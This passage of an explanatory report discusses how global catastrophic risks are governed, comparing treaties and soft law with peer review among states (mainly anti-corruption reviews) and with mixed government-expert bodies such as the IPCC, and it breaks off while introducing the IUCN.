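# Peer Review and Mixed Government and Non-Governmental Expert Bodies in the Governance of Global Catastrophic Risk

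## Global catastrophic risks and the limits of treaties

In peer review among states, governments assess one state's performance against standards they have agreed on. A hybrid expert body is a standing body in which governments and outside experts (scientists, practitioners and others who do not act on a government's instructions) both have a formal role. These are two possible ways of managing global catastrophic risks. Such risks, which include nuclear war and severe pandemics, could plausibly kill a large share of humanity. Treaties are the usual legal instrument against them, but some risks have no treaty, and some treaties give nobody the power to check on member states or make them comply.

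### Which risks count

Many writers set the threshold for a global catastrophe at the deaths of a tenth of the world's population, which today means about 800 million people. *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024) uses that figure in its survey of how the world governs these risks. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025), a review for the United Nations disaster-reduction office and the International Science Council, calls the figure arbitrary but adopts it because it has become the field's shorthand. An older definition, by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, sets the threshold at only 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars in losses. In 2022, Luke Kemp and other colleagues preferred a threshold of a quarter of the population, together with severe disruption of systems such as food supply, to reserve the term for disasters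 without historical precedent.

COVID-19 counts as a global catastrophe under Bostrom and Ćirković's definition, but not under one that requires the death of a tenth of humanity. Sundaram and Mani give a low estimate of about 7 million deaths and a high estimate of as many as 20 million. Even the 1918 influenza, at the highest estimate of 100 million deaths, killed only 5.4% of the people then alive. The Black Death is one of the very few events that may have killed more than 10%. Anyone who judges an institution in this field therefore has to rely on evidence from smaller disasters.

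The list of global catastrophic risks is fairly stable. Rhodes and Kemp consider eight: artificial intelligence, asteroid impact, pandemics together with biological and chemical warfare, climate change, solar geoengineering (cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight), nuclear warfare, super-volcanic eruptions, and risks nobody has yet identified. Their likelihood remains guesswork. According to Sundaram and Mani, the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of a volcanic catastrophe this century at 1 in 10,000, and two later authors put it as high as 1 in 6. The estimates differ partly because Ord meant the loss of humanity's long-term future, while the later authors meant an eruption large enough to threaten civilisation.

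Most of these risks cross borders, and for some of them everyone's safety depends on the most careless state. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* makes this argument about made-to-order genetic material. Suppliers can screen orders for dangerous sequences, but a customer whom one supplier turns away can try another in a country without a screening rule. If a large nuclear war caused a nuclear winter, food production would collapse worldwide, including in countries that took no part in the war. By contrast, one capable state could protect everyone from an asteroid, and NASA shifted an asteroid's path in a 2022 test. Climate change depends on total emissions, which tempts each state to leave the cuts to others. This is a collective action problem, and Rhodes and Kemp judge that existing institutions have largely failed to deal with it.

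### What a treaty does

A treaty is a written agreement that legally binds the states that consent to it. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), itself a treaty, sets out the general rules for making, keeping and leaving treaties.

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. A state can consent by signing, by ratifying (formally confirming, usually after approval at home), or by joining later. A government that is developing a dangerous technology can therefore avoid a treaty's rules by not joining, unless the same rules are also part of customary international law, as the 1925 ban on using chemical and biological weapons in war is. Amendments also bind only the parties that accept them, which is a problem in fields where the science moves quickly.

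Once a treaty is in force, Article 26 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties obliges the parties to perform it in good faith, and Article 27 bars them from using domestic law as an excuse for not doing so. Verification means checking, under agreed rights of access, whether a state is complying with a treaty. The convention grants no such rights, so negotiators have to write them into each treaty, and sometimes they cannot agree to do so.

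The general law of treaties offers little means of enforcement. If one party commits a material breach, Article 60 lets the others suspend or end the treaty under certain conditions. This is a real penalty in a trade agreement, but in a ban on plague weapons it would also release the law-abiding states from the ban, which they are unlikely to want. The UN Security Council can take stronger measures, but its five permanent members hold vetoes. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises the same five states as nuclear powers and commits them to disarm. Sundaram and Mani note that the Council has enforced only the treaty's rules against the spread of weapons, and never the duty to disarm.

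States can also leave a treaty, usually under its own terms. If the treaty has no withdrawal terms, Article 56 allows withdrawal only if the parties intended to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and requires twelve months' notice. The United States and Russia have abandoned several of their bilateral arms control agreements, including those on anti-ballistic missiles and intermediate-range forces.

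Treaties are also slow. *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health*, an article on the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, argues that treaties have a legitimacy that makes governments more willing to implement them and courts more willing to uphold the resulting measures. It also notes that negotiations may collapse or produce an unworkable text, and that the costs come long before the benefits. The tobacco treaty's protocol on illicit trade was adopted in 2012 but took another six years to enter into force.

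### Soft law

Governments that cannot get a treaty, or do not want one, often use soft law, meaning standards, pledges and recommendations that states accept without legal obligation. The line between the two is not always clear, and the International Law Commission, the UN body that clarifies and develops international law, is now trying to define it. In June, Fife (2026) presented the work of the Commission's drafting committee in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*. The draft covers written agreements between states or international organisations that create no rights, obligations or other binding effects under international law. Whether an agreement is binding depends on the participants' intention. An explicit statement that it is not legally binding is "normally sufficient", though the rest of the text may contradict it, and a label such as "memorandum of understanding" does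 not settle the question.

Solar geoengineering shows what soft law can and cannot do. In 2010 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity decided that no geoengineering that might harm biodiversity should go ahead until the science was adequate, with an exception for small controlled studies. Rhodes and Kemp describe the decision as a de facto moratorium. But it is not legally binding, the convention has no means of enforcing it, and the United States, one of the most likely developers of the technology, is not a party. Anyone who ignores the decision may still face political consequences.

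### What existing law covers

In their 2019 survey for the Global Challenges Foundation, Rhodes and Kemp examined which institutions dealt with each hazard and what those institutions left out. The table summarizes their findings but omits unknown risks, for which they found no established arrangements.

| Hazard | What existed in 2019 | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear warfare | Many treaties on testing, spread and reduction of weapons; international inspections | Arsenals still large enough for a nuclear winter; very little on coping with one |
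| Climate change | A UN framework convention and the Paris Agreement | Weak compliance mechanisms; no mechanism for tipping points |
| Chemical weapons | A ban with inspections | Ambiguous exceptions for law enforcement |
| Biological weapons | A ban | No verification; little capacity to keep up with the science |
| Pandemics | Binding health regulations and wide surveillance networks | National capacities too weak to contain a major outbreak |
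| Solar geoengineering | A ban on military use; a non-binding moratorium | No binding rules on civilian research or deployment |
| Catastrophic uses of AI | Company self-regulation, expert communities, stalled talks on autonomous weapons | No direct law on human-level systems; almost none on cyberwarfare |
| Asteroid impact | Good monitoring by space agencies and expert networks | Limited preparation for an actual impact |
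| Super-volcanic eruption | Scientific networks | No organisation with a mandate; no standard alert levels |

The upper rows show that a hazard can be covered by many laws and still be poorly controlled. Rhodes and Kemp write that the institutions for climate change and nuclear weapons "often lack clear enforcement and compliance mechanisms". The sharpest contrast is between chemical and biological weapons, which are both comprehensively banned. The chemical convention has an inspection organisation with about 500 people and a yearly budget of around €70 million. The biological convention had a support unit of three people and no inspectors, after an attempt to negotiate verification failed in the early 2000s. No central body coordinates this work or looks out for new dangers.

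For the risks lower down the table, outside experts already do much of the governing. Volcanologists run the observation networks that take the place of an international regime, and scientists in space agencies and research institutes do most of the work on asteroids. Rhodes and Kemp think the asteroid arrangement works well technically, but they worry about what happens if a major funder withdraws and about who gets to count as an expert.

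The row on AI is the most out of date. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, and the Council of Europe opened a treaty on AI for signature that September, though neither covers national defence. The survey's broader conclusion has held up better. In 2025, Sundaram and Mani still found governance fragmented and in many cases insufficient, but their finding is not fully independent because they rely heavily on the earlier survey and work at the Cambridge centre that produced it.

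The statistical evidence only partly supports strengthening weak treaties by adding the mechanisms they lack. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* brought together 224 quantitative studies of treaties and pooled the 82 of higher quality. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman's summary for policymakers, reports that trade and finance treaties produced measurable progress towards their aims, but treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea and security did not. Outside trade and finance, enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was the only design feature compared that seemed to help. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency were not associated with better results.

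This result weakens the case for governing by review, which consists largely of oversight and transparency. Yet Poirier and Hoffman also found larger effects when researchers measured from signature than from ratification or entry into force. They suggest that treaties may work mainly by drawing governments into shared norms, and less through the slow legal process that follows signature. If so, a procedure that brings officials together to discuss one another's conduct might have some of the same effect without a treaty.

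Neither finding applies straightforwardly to catastrophic risk. A ban on biological weapons succeeds when nothing happens, which leaves little to measure statistically. Averages across whole policy fields also hide successes such as the treaties protecting the ozone layer, which Rhodes and Kemp count as effective.

### Two other tools

In peer review among states, the reviewed government typically reports on itself, other governments question it and make recommendations, and a later follow-up shows whether it acted on them. Joint External Evaluations, coordinated by the World Health Organization, apply a similar idea to health. Countries volunteer to have outsiders assess their laboratories, disease surveillance and other capacities that the International Health Regulations require. Sundaram and Mani point out that nobody enforces the results.

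A hybrid expert body usually studies a danger, whereas peer review examines a particular state. Governments and outside experts share the work of appointing members, writing, approving or voting, and the division varies between bodies. The best-known case is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, in which scientists write reports on the state of climate knowledge and governments approve them. Such a report, called an assessment, can describe for all governments how fast the planet is warming without judging any one government's policy.

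Both tools differ from the peer review of academic journals, in which an editor asks specialists whether a manuscript is sound enough to publish. Climate scientists on the panel draw on papers that have been through that process, but governments approve the panel's report in a separate and partly political step. Peer review among states examines what a government has done rather than a manuscript.

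Peer review and hybrid expert bodies can start without ratification by dozens of parliaments, which makes them attractive where a treaty is years away. But Rhodes and Kemp warn that intergovernmental bodies are already short of money and that poorer states struggle to take part in existing forums. Every new review round or panel adds to that burden. A review or report also does not by itself give inspectors a right to enter a laboratory or impose a penalty on a state that ignores it. What can these tools add where treaties on catastrophic risk are absent, weak or slow, and what can they not add?

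## How states review one another, and where outside experts take part

Members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy states, have reviewed one another's foreign aid since the early 1960s. *Peer Review* (Pagani, 2002), a paper from the OECD's legal staff, defines peer review as the "systematic examination and assessment" of one state's performance by other states. The aim is to help the reviewed state make better policy, adopt good practices and comply with agreed standards.

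Pagani also named four features that every such review must have, listed in *Peer Review in Financial Integrity Matters*, a background paper for a UN panel (Carraro and Jongen, 2020). The review must have a basis, such as a treaty article or a decision by an international organisation, and standards to measure the state against, which can be laws, guidelines or principles. It also needs reviewers (normally other states, sometimes with the organisation's permanent staff, its secretariat) and procedures for them to follow.

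### How peer review differs from other checks

*A Peer-Review Mechanism for the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention* (Revill, 2013) compares five review systems and concludes that they "are not inspections or audits". Peer reviewers try to help the host government improve and generally go only where it lets them, whereas inspectors and auditors look mainly for faults, and an inspector may have a legal right to enter a site. Peer review is not verification either, because verification depends on agreed rights of access. Reviewers may notice a treaty breach, but a government determined to hide one can usually keep them away from it.

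Peer review also differs from a court case because a reviewer's recommendation, unlike a judgment, creates no legal duty, even when the underlying standard is law. For example, the OECD's anti-bribery convention requires its members to make bribing foreign officials a crime, but a government may legally decline reviewers' advice to hire more prosecutors.

The UN's human rights committees come closer to peer review, since they too examine reports from states. But their members serve as independent experts, whereas peer reviewers represent governments. Some of the officials Jongen (2018) interviewed for *The authority of peer reviews among states in the global governance of corruption* saw an advantage in reviewers from other governments, who deal with similar problems at home and may have a better sense of the conditions in which a reform has to work.

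### Two reviews, stage by stage

Much of the detailed research on peer review concerns corruption. Since 1999, the OECD's Working Group on Bribery has examined how members of the anti-bribery convention, who numbered 44 by 2021, deal with companies that pay bribes abroad. The review of the UN Convention against Corruption, which began in 2010, applies to almost every country and covers a much wider range of laws. With foreign bribery, as with several catastrophic risks, a government that enforces the rules puts its own companies at a disadvantage unless other governments do the same.

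Carraro and Jongen divide a review into five stages. The table gives their comparison, as of 2020, of the two reviews and the one that the Organization of American States runs for its anti-corruption convention.

| Stage | OECD Working Group on Bribery | UN anti-corruption review | Inter-American review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting information | Questionnaire; compulsory visit after the first phase | Questionnaire; optional visit | Questionnaires from the state and from civil society; optional visit |
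| Evaluation | Two countries, then the whole group | Two countries | Two countries, then a committee |
| Adopting the report | Consensus minus one | Agreement between reviewers and the state | Decision of the committee |
| Publication | Full report | Summary; full report only if the state agrees | Full report |
| Follow-up | Frequent, with repeat reviews if needed | No systematic follow-up | Check in a later round |

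### Collecting information

A review normally starts with the state assessing itself in a questionnaire. Completing it can be useful even before any reviewer arrives. OECD delegates told Jongen (2021, *Peer review and compliance with international anti-corruption norms*) that it brought together departments that all had to act against bribery, some of which knew little about the working group. But self-assessment also lets the government present the facts first, so the review depends heavily on who else can supply them.

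From the second phase of the OECD review onwards, examiners visit the country for about a week, and the government cannot refuse the visit. They hear from companies and from civil society groups, such as charities and campaign groups. The working group typically also invites written submissions, according to *Strengthening the UNCAC Implementation Review Mechanism* (2022) by the UNCAC Coalition, a network of civil society groups that campaigns for a stronger UN review.

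The UN rules leave much more to the government under review, which can decline a visit and decides whether the reviewers hear from outsiders and from which ones. "We are at the mercy of the state party under review," a UN official told Jongen. In practice, few governments exclude outsiders altogether. Carraro and Jongen cite UN figures showing some outside involvement in 89% of the reviews completed in the first cycle and almost 97% of those from the first three years of the second. These figures do not show whether governments included critics or invited only sympathetic outsiders.

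In the Inter-American review, civil society organisations can fill in the same questionnaire as the government, so the reviewers can compare the two accounts. The answers go online, and reviewers who visit the country meet the organisations that responded. Those organisations can also present their recommendations to the reviewing committee before its plenary session, but they have no vote on the report.

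Outside experts can write the state's own submission. Ghana took this approach in the African Peer Review Mechanism, a voluntary review of how African Union members govern themselves. It had experts at independent research institutions, rather than officials, draft its national report. Carraro and Jongen write that the people involved considered the report highly objective.

Even where a visit is compulsory, the state under review may influence what the reviewers see. In *Who Reviews Whom, Where and Why?*, Iannantuoni, Dietrich and Reinsberg (2022) studied the OECD's reviews of foreign aid, in which examiners visit a country that receives aid from the donor under review. They found that the donors' own interests had some effect on which countries the examiners visited between 1996 and 2020. A government with dozens of high-security laboratories would have similar reasons to suggest that reviewers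 visit the best-run ones.

### Evaluation

In both the OECD and UN anti-corruption reviews, officials from two other states do most of the evaluating, with help from the secretariat. These officials are usually experts in the subject, such as prosecutors, judges and specialist civil servants, but they are not outside experts because they work for a state.

The African mechanism gives outsiders a larger part. According to a United Nations overview, a seven-person Panel of Eminent Persons oversees the process, and one member leads the mission that visits each country and prepares an independent report. The participating heads of state appoint prominent Africans to the panel, but the members do not serve as government delegates, which makes this review closer than the others to a hybrid expert body.

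States might try to have friendly governments review them. The UN review guards against this by choosing reviewers by lot. In the OECD's aid reviews, the secretariat proposes the examiners and members can object, which leaves room for lobbying. Yet Iannantuoni and colleagues analysed 516 of these reviews from 1962 to 2020 and found that donors were no more likely to get examiners who shared their strategic interests or ideology. Practical criteria, such as avoiding repeated pairings, explained the choices better. This is reassuring, but it comes from an experienced secretariat working with like-minded donors, and states might lobby harder over who reviews their weapons research.

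After the two lead countries have finished, the whole OECD working group questions the state and discusses the draft. In the UN review, the other parties never discuss the individual report, so a government that suspects its neighbour was treated too leniently has little evidence and no occasion to object.

Members may not comment on one another's practices even when all of them are invited to. Under an international agreement on corporate tax avoidance, 127 members could in principle comment. Carraro and Jongen cite research showing that in the 2017 report on one of the agreement's standards, none of the 44 countries under review received comments from more than ten others. They also describe fatigue among the states under review. In 2015, Nepal was preparing for its UN human rights review while also reporting to three of the UN's expert committees, which left the responsible section of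 its ministry with no capacity to spare.

### Adopting the report

States under review can nearly always comment on the draft report, but their power to block it varies. The OECD working group uses "consensus minus one", which means it adopts the report unless a state other than the one under review objects. In the UN review, the examiners and the government settle the text through what the rules call "constructive dialogue", and in principle the government can refuse to agree.

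Officials disagree about which procedure is better. In Jongen's 2018 interviews, several delegates, mostly from Western Europe, suspected that governments could tone down their own UN reports. Jongen argues that this suspicion does damage even if it is wrong, because other states see too little of the process to judge. Several African and Asia-Pacific delegates defended the UN procedure because they thought a government that helps write a report feels ownership of the recommendations and is more inclined to carry them out. One Asia-Pacific delegate also worried that examiners who could write whatever they wanted might use the report to criticise a country's political system.

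Politics can still influence reviews under consensus minus one. A state cannot veto its own report, but a friendly government can argue on its behalf. Delegates also have a selfish reason to defend other countries, because a recommendation to one country tends to become the standard for the next. Several delegates admitted to Jongen that they had been lenient towards neighbours or countries with similar legal systems. The full meeting corrects some of this leniency, because governments that had to accept a difficult recommendation tend to insist that others get the same one.

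Outside experts have hardly any formal say at this stage. The Inter-American body that adopts reports is called the Committee of Experts, but member states select its experts. In the African mechanism, the heads of state discuss the mission's report among themselves.

### Publication

The OECD working group publishes every full report online. The UN review automatically publishes only an executive summary. By 2020, just over half of the states under review had released the full report, and in October 2022 the UNCAC Coalition counted 97 full reports from the first cycle and 27 from the second. The Council of Europe's Group of States against Corruption also needs the government's consent to publish its anti-corruption reviews, but the vast majority are published, so an established practice of publishing seems to work there almost as well as a rule.

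Publication lets outsiders act as critics. Carraro and Jongen mention several cases of Latin American civil society groups using Inter-American recommendations to press for reforms at home. Transparency International, an anti-corruption organisation, independently rates how actively each country enforces the OECD convention. Most reviews exclude outsiders from the session that discusses a country, although the UN's human rights review webcasts it.

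### Follow-up

According to the UNCAC Coalition, the OECD working group can respond in twelve ways to a member that fails to implement the convention adequately. For example, it can ask for extra reports, send a high-level mission, hold the country back from the next phase or make it repeat the evaluation. One delegate told Jongen that a repeat would be "the very worst of the bad things that could happen to us". Delegates dread it because it takes officials in many departments away from their normal work.

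The UN review has so far relied on states to volunteer information about their progress since their review. By September 2019, 145 of 169 states had provided some, but they used no common format and no one checked it systematically. The Inter-American review does check progress, but slowly. Its sixth round, which began in 2020, looked at recommendations from a round that began in 2008.

In December 2025 the parties to the UN convention adopted a resolution on a second phase of reviews. The UNCAC Coalition's *Analysis of CoSP11 resolution on the next phase of the IRM* explains that these reviews will cover what governments have done about earlier findings. Many of those findings are already 10 to 15 years old. Governments will still decide whether to publish the full report, consider outside evidence or report on progress afterwards. The second phase is expected to start in mid-2027, according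 to the UNCAC Coalition's *Finalizing the UNCAC IRM next phase key review documents* (August 2026).

### Why a review might change what a government does

If a government may legally ignore the recommendations, why would it follow them? Jongen's 2021 study distinguishes three processes: transparency, pressure and learning.

Transparency matters when each government's willingness to act depends on what the others do. A finance ministry that sees foreign competitors facing prosecution has less reason to fear that its own exporters will lose business if it enforces the rules. Without a review, it may be hard to find out whether those competitors are being prosecuted, because most states publish little about their investigations. Transparency also makes the other two processes possible, since nobody can press a government or learn from it without knowing what it has done.

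Pressure can come from other governments or from the public. In the OECD group, delegates question one another several times a year, and a country that refuses to cooperate may get slower help from others with its own investigations. Public pressure can be stronger because voters and newspapers target ministers, not just the officials who attend meetings in Paris. Both kinds of pressure make doing nothing more damaging, politically and economically.

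Learning helps governments that are willing to comply but do not know how. Prosecutors compare difficult cases and get to know foreign colleagues whom they can later call. Some reviews also lead to practical help. The UN review identified nearly 4,000 needs for technical assistance in 108 countries in its first ten years. People may also change their minds about what is acceptable. When delegates from one new OECD member were uncooperative, the others told them that "this is not how we do things here".

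Pressure and learning can conflict, because officials who expect public criticism have a reason to hide problems their colleagues could advise them on. OECD delegates generally accept that their review involves both. In the UN review, several Western European delegates wanted pressure, while delegates from some other regions thought it was inappropriate in an exercise meant for mutual learning.

### What officials think of the reviews

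For the 2018 study, Jongen surveyed people who took part in the OECD, Council of Europe and UN anti-corruption reviews. Jongen received answers from 272 of 558 officials and also conducted 45 interviews. The study measured authority, meaning how far participants accept a review as legitimate. They could judge its legitimacy by whether its purpose is appropriate, its procedures are fair and it can deliver useful results. Some of the average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 4, are below.

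| Does the review ... | OECD | Council of Europe | UN |
|---|---|---|---|
| put pressure on states through their peers? | 2.92 | 2.69 | 2.30 |
| create public pressure? | 2.61 | 2.61 | 2.10 |
| give an accurate picture of each state? | 2.96 | 3.07 | 2.68 |
| promote learning? | 2.94 | 2.97 | 2.91 |
| identify needs for technical assistance? | 2.44 | 2.34 | 2.85 |
| avoid political bias? | 2.44 | 2.97 | 2.60 |

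The UN review scores clearly lower on pressure. The interviews suggest this is because its members do not discuss individual reports, there is no regular follow-up, and diplomats with little knowledge of the subject attend many of the meetings. The scores for learning are almost the same, so a weak review may still teach officials something. Ratings differed by region, however, with African delegates rating learning in the UN review at 3.20 and Western Europeans at 2.50.

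Jongen found that the Council of Europe's review had the most authority overall. The OECD's review did worse on political bias, partly because delegates thought the United States had too much influence. The United States sends large, well-prepared delegations, and the convention largely follows US law. Some of the same delegates also said American involvement made the group effective against laggards.

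Trust among delegates was about the same in all three groups, although Jongen had expected more in the two smaller ones. Jongen thinks this is probably because specialists carry out the evaluations in all three and share professional norms across borders. The finding is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants a worldwide review of some catastrophic risk.

The 2021 study looks more closely at the OECD group, using 74 survey responses from 2015 and 17 interviews from 2014 to 2020. About three-quarters of respondents thought the group exerted peer pressure to a large extent or completely, and about half thought the same of public pressure. Nine in ten delegates felt pressure to carry out the recommendations they had received.

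But their colleagues in other ministries, who never had to face the working group, often felt much less pressure to comply. One delegate informed the government of a negative report and found that it "hardly caused a stir". Many of those interviewed thought that everything depended on political will, which scandals could create. The United Kingdom passed its Bribery Act after a scandal and a threat from the working group to blacklist British companies, and Germany stepped up enforcement after the Siemens affair. Governments could then use the recommendations that reviewers had already made. Preparations for a rare catastrophe may attract just as little attention until something goes wrong, and by then it may be too late to use the reviewers' advice.

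Both studies belong to a larger project based at Maastricht University. In *The Authority of Peer Reviews Among States*, Conzelmann, Carraro and colleagues extended the comparison to trade, economic policy and human rights, again using a survey, interviews and documents. They too found that authority varied between reviews, and tried to explain the differences by each review's design, its policy field and the size and diversity of its membership. Drawing on the project, Carraro and Jongen report that participants considered reviews by subject specialists more objective than reviews by diplomats. Delegates also found specific, realistic recommendations the most useful.

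### Opinions and conduct

These surveys record what participants believe. Participants may overrate an exercise they have worked on for years, and those who answered may differ from those who did not. Jongen left out businesses and campaigners, who often knew too little about the details to judge them. The 2018 study did not measure compliance, and the 2021 study does not claim that the review caused any reform. The two studies are also not independent tests, because both use the 2015 survey of OECD delegates.

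Enforcement has been weaker than the ratings suggest. By 2018 all 44 members of the OECD convention had made foreign bribery a crime, as the treaty requires. Yet 21 of them had never concluded a case, according to an OECD publication cited by Jongen. Transparency International counted seven active enforcers in 2018 and only four in 2020, although six countries had improved. Tax reviews also show little overall improvement. An OECD-backed forum on exchanging tax information had assessed 62 jurisdictions twice by April 2020. Carraro and Jongen report that ratings had improved for 12, fallen for 13 and stayed the same for 37.

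The best evidence of an effect on behaviour comes from Vietnam, where Nathan Jensen and Edmund Malesky used survey experiments to study bribes by foreign companies entering the market. According to Carraro and Jongen's summary, companies from member states of the OECD convention became less likely to pay bribes after the working group's third phase of reviews began in 2010, but only if their home governments did at least some enforcing. Companies from countries outside the convention seem to have paid more. The timing suggests that the reviews contributed, but the evidence comes from only one country, and some of the bribery may have shifted to competitors whose governments were not under review.

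### Publicity and frankness

Carraro and Jongen conclude that openness generally strengthens a peer review, because people outside government can only hold ministers to recommendations they know about. But they also found that it can make officials less willing to speak freely. OECD delegates worry about publicity, and one told Jongen that delegates sometimes spend more time negotiating the wording of press statements than the wording of the evaluation reports.

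The OECD group closes its meetings but publishes its reports. Delegates can be blunt with one another, and one described the discussion of their own country as involving "quite a lot of aggression", but the government under review cannot block publication. This looks like the best of the three arrangements compared here. Privacy alone does not make delegates frank, since the UN review's meetings are also closed and one delegate described them as "just countries reading out statements". The Council of Europe's review creates as much public pressure as the OECD's even though governments may withhold reports, so compulsory publication may matter less than whether reports are usually published. These conclusions are uncertain because they rest on only three reviews, which differ in many other ways. Corruption reports also seldom contain anything that would help an attacker, whereas a full account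 of a laboratory's weaknesses might.

Some reviews go further and publish ratings or blacklists, which journalists and investors can understand quickly. Most commentators agree that blacklists get governments to change their laws quickly. Some doubt that they achieve much more, because a government can pass the required law and then not use it, which researchers call mock compliance. Pagani thought that naming and shaming worked only where the rules were clear and the countries accepted them, and that otherwise the discussion could turn into a quarrel over rankings.

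## Expert bodies that join governments and independent scientists

In most peer reviews, outside experts supply information and officials make the judgments. Hybrid expert bodies give outsiders a larger role. These bodies can be compared by who appoints their members, who writes the text, who approves it, and who, if anyone, has to respond to it.

Hybrid bodies also differ in these respects from three other arrangements. In a UN group of governmental experts, such as those that have discussed cyberattacks, governments choose the members, who speak for their states and negotiate the report among themselves. A government may set up an independent commission, but the commission's members write and approve the report alone. For example, Australia set up the Canberra Commission on the Elimination of Nuclear Weapons in 1995, and its members published their recommendations the following year and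 disbanded. A campaigning organisation, such as the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, chooses its own staff and positions, and governments have no formal part in it.

The table applies the questions to four hybrid bodies: the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the International Union for Conservation of Nature, the International Asteroid Warning Network, and the expert panels of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

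| Body | Who appoints? | Who writes? | Who approves? | Who must respond? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate panel | Governments and observer organisations nominate authors; an elected bureau selects them | Scientists | Governments, line by line for the summary | Nobody |
| Conservation union | Governments and NGOs join as members and elect the heads of expert commissions | Members draft motions; experts write assessments | Both groups of members vote on motions | Nobody |
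| Asteroid network | Observatories and space agencies sign up | Astronomers | No government approval | Nobody |
| Ozone panels | Governments nominate many of the experts | Experts | The panels themselves | Treaty parties must reassess their controls |

### How the climate panel writes a report

The UN General Assembly gave the IPCC its mandate in December 1988. In each cycle the panel publishes three main reports, on climate science, on impacts and adaptation, and on mitigation (cutting emissions), followed by a synthesis. As Keating (2026) explains in *Q&A*, the rules require reports to be relevant to policy but neutral about it. Authors can set out what it would take to limit warming to 1.5°C but cannot tell governments to do it.

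The IPCC's published procedures (IPCC, 2018) divide the work between scientists and governments. Governments first agree on the outline, schedule and budget. They and observer organisations then nominate authors, and a bureau elected by governments makes the selection. The bureau can also pick scientists whom nobody nominated, and it must aim for a range of views and regions. The authors draft chapters from published research. Other experts comment on the first draft, and experts and governments comment on the second. Afterwards the panel publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies.

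Governments "accept" the chapters, which means that they consider them comprehensive, objective and balanced without having gone through them line by line. They "approve" the summary for policymakers after discussing every line. The distinction matters because a full report runs to more than a thousand pages and the summary to about thirty. Hughes (2024) writes in *The Politics of Approval* that hardly anyone except reviewers, other researchers and students reads whole chapters.

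An approval session usually lasts about five days. The co-chairs project the draft on a screen and go through it with delegates passage by passage. Delegates propose changes, and the authors judge whether each change still fits the underlying report. This prevents governments from inserting whatever they like, but Hughes found that sentences may still become vaguer or disappear. Lobbyists for environmental groups and the oil and coal industries could also suggest wording until the second round of reports, when a co-chair asked them to let only governments speak.

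Many of the disputes are about who should cut emissions. Before governments approved the 2014 summary on mitigation, one commenter argued that developing countries had produced 48% of emissions since 1850, so it was biased to say that developed countries bear much of the responsibility for climate change. China complained that the draft focused on 2000 to 2010 and neglected historical emissions per person. At the session in Berlin, governments removed graphs that sorted countries' emissions by income group, though the graphs stayed in the full report.

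The rules also let authors change a chapter after governments have accepted it, if the change is needed to make the chapter consistent with the summary. This seems backwards, since the summary is supposed to reflect the chapters. But the authors must list these changes in writing, and the rules call for consulting them on whether the summary is consistent with the main report.

### What approval buys, and what it costs

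A government that has agreed to every line of a summary cannot easily dismiss it in the next climate negotiation. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) describes this political support as the main advantage of the IPCC's procedure, because it helps the findings enter national and international policy directly. Some observers credit the IPCC's 2013 and 2014 reports with informing the Paris Agreement's temperature goal.

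Governments also influence what scientists study. Hughes notes that few scientists had studied the 1.5°C goal before negotiators put it in the Paris Agreement. The negotiators then invited the IPCC to write a special report on the goal, which made it a respectable subject for research. It is therefore hard to say how much the science and the agreement each influenced the other.

Pouget and colleagues estimate that the whole process, including approval, takes five to seven years. That would be too slow for a danger that changes from month to month. They add that critics have accused the IPCC of making overly optimistic predictions for the sake of compromise.

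Ownership is also uneven. Fourteen countries supplied 60% of the authors who drafted the summaries in the last two completed cycles, with 34% coming from the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom. Poorer governments may also arrive less prepared. In an IPCC survey that Hughes cites, 31.6% of responding developing and transition countries had reviewed none of the drafts in two earlier cycles, compared with 12.5% of developed countries. The true gap is probably wider, because only 19 developing and transition countries replied.

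### The dispute over the current reports

The seventh cycle began in July 2023, and governments have delayed it without disputing any of its findings. In January 2024 they agreed to publish the synthesis in 2029, but they have failed at six sessions in a row to settle when the three main reports will come out. Many governments want all three in time for the Paris Agreement's second global stocktake, a review of collective progress that ends in late 2028 and informs the next national targets. Supporters of a later schedule argue that developing countries need more time to review the drafts. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the October session in Addis Ababa names India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia among the loudest of these supporters.

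The October session left four possible timetables. Under the two fastest, all three reports would be ready by September or October 2028. Under the slowest, two would not appear until 2029. Bomzan (2026) points out in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* that the technical phase of the stocktake ends in June 2028. Even the fastest timetables would deliver only the climate science report by then, although the other two reports could still reach ministers before the final summit.

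The dispute spread to the budget because some governments thought certain budget proposals favoured one timetable over another. Without a budget for 2027, the secretariat could not have spent even the money it already had. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the resumed session in December reports that governments agreed on a partial budget and put off the timetable again. More than 30 African countries had warned that poor electricity and internet connections would make an online session difficult for them, and a negotiator from Chad said that fewer than ten had managed to take part.

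The next session is in Singapore in March 2027, but the panel's chair, Jim Skea, had said that all the reports could appear by the end of 2028 only if governments decided before the end of 2026. The stocktake will therefore probably have to do without at least one of them. The IPCC's press release said the budget would let its work continue. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the working group on climate science, called that "misleading" because the work would continue "under very difficult conditions", according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). Seeking consensus gives governments a sense of ownership, but it also allows a few of them to delay the reports for everyone else.

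### A union in which NGOs vote

The International Union for Conservation of Nature, founded in 1948, admits NGOs as full members alongside governments. Its roughly 1,400 members include states, government agencies, NGOs and Indigenous peoples' organisations. They meet every four years to vote on conservation motions.

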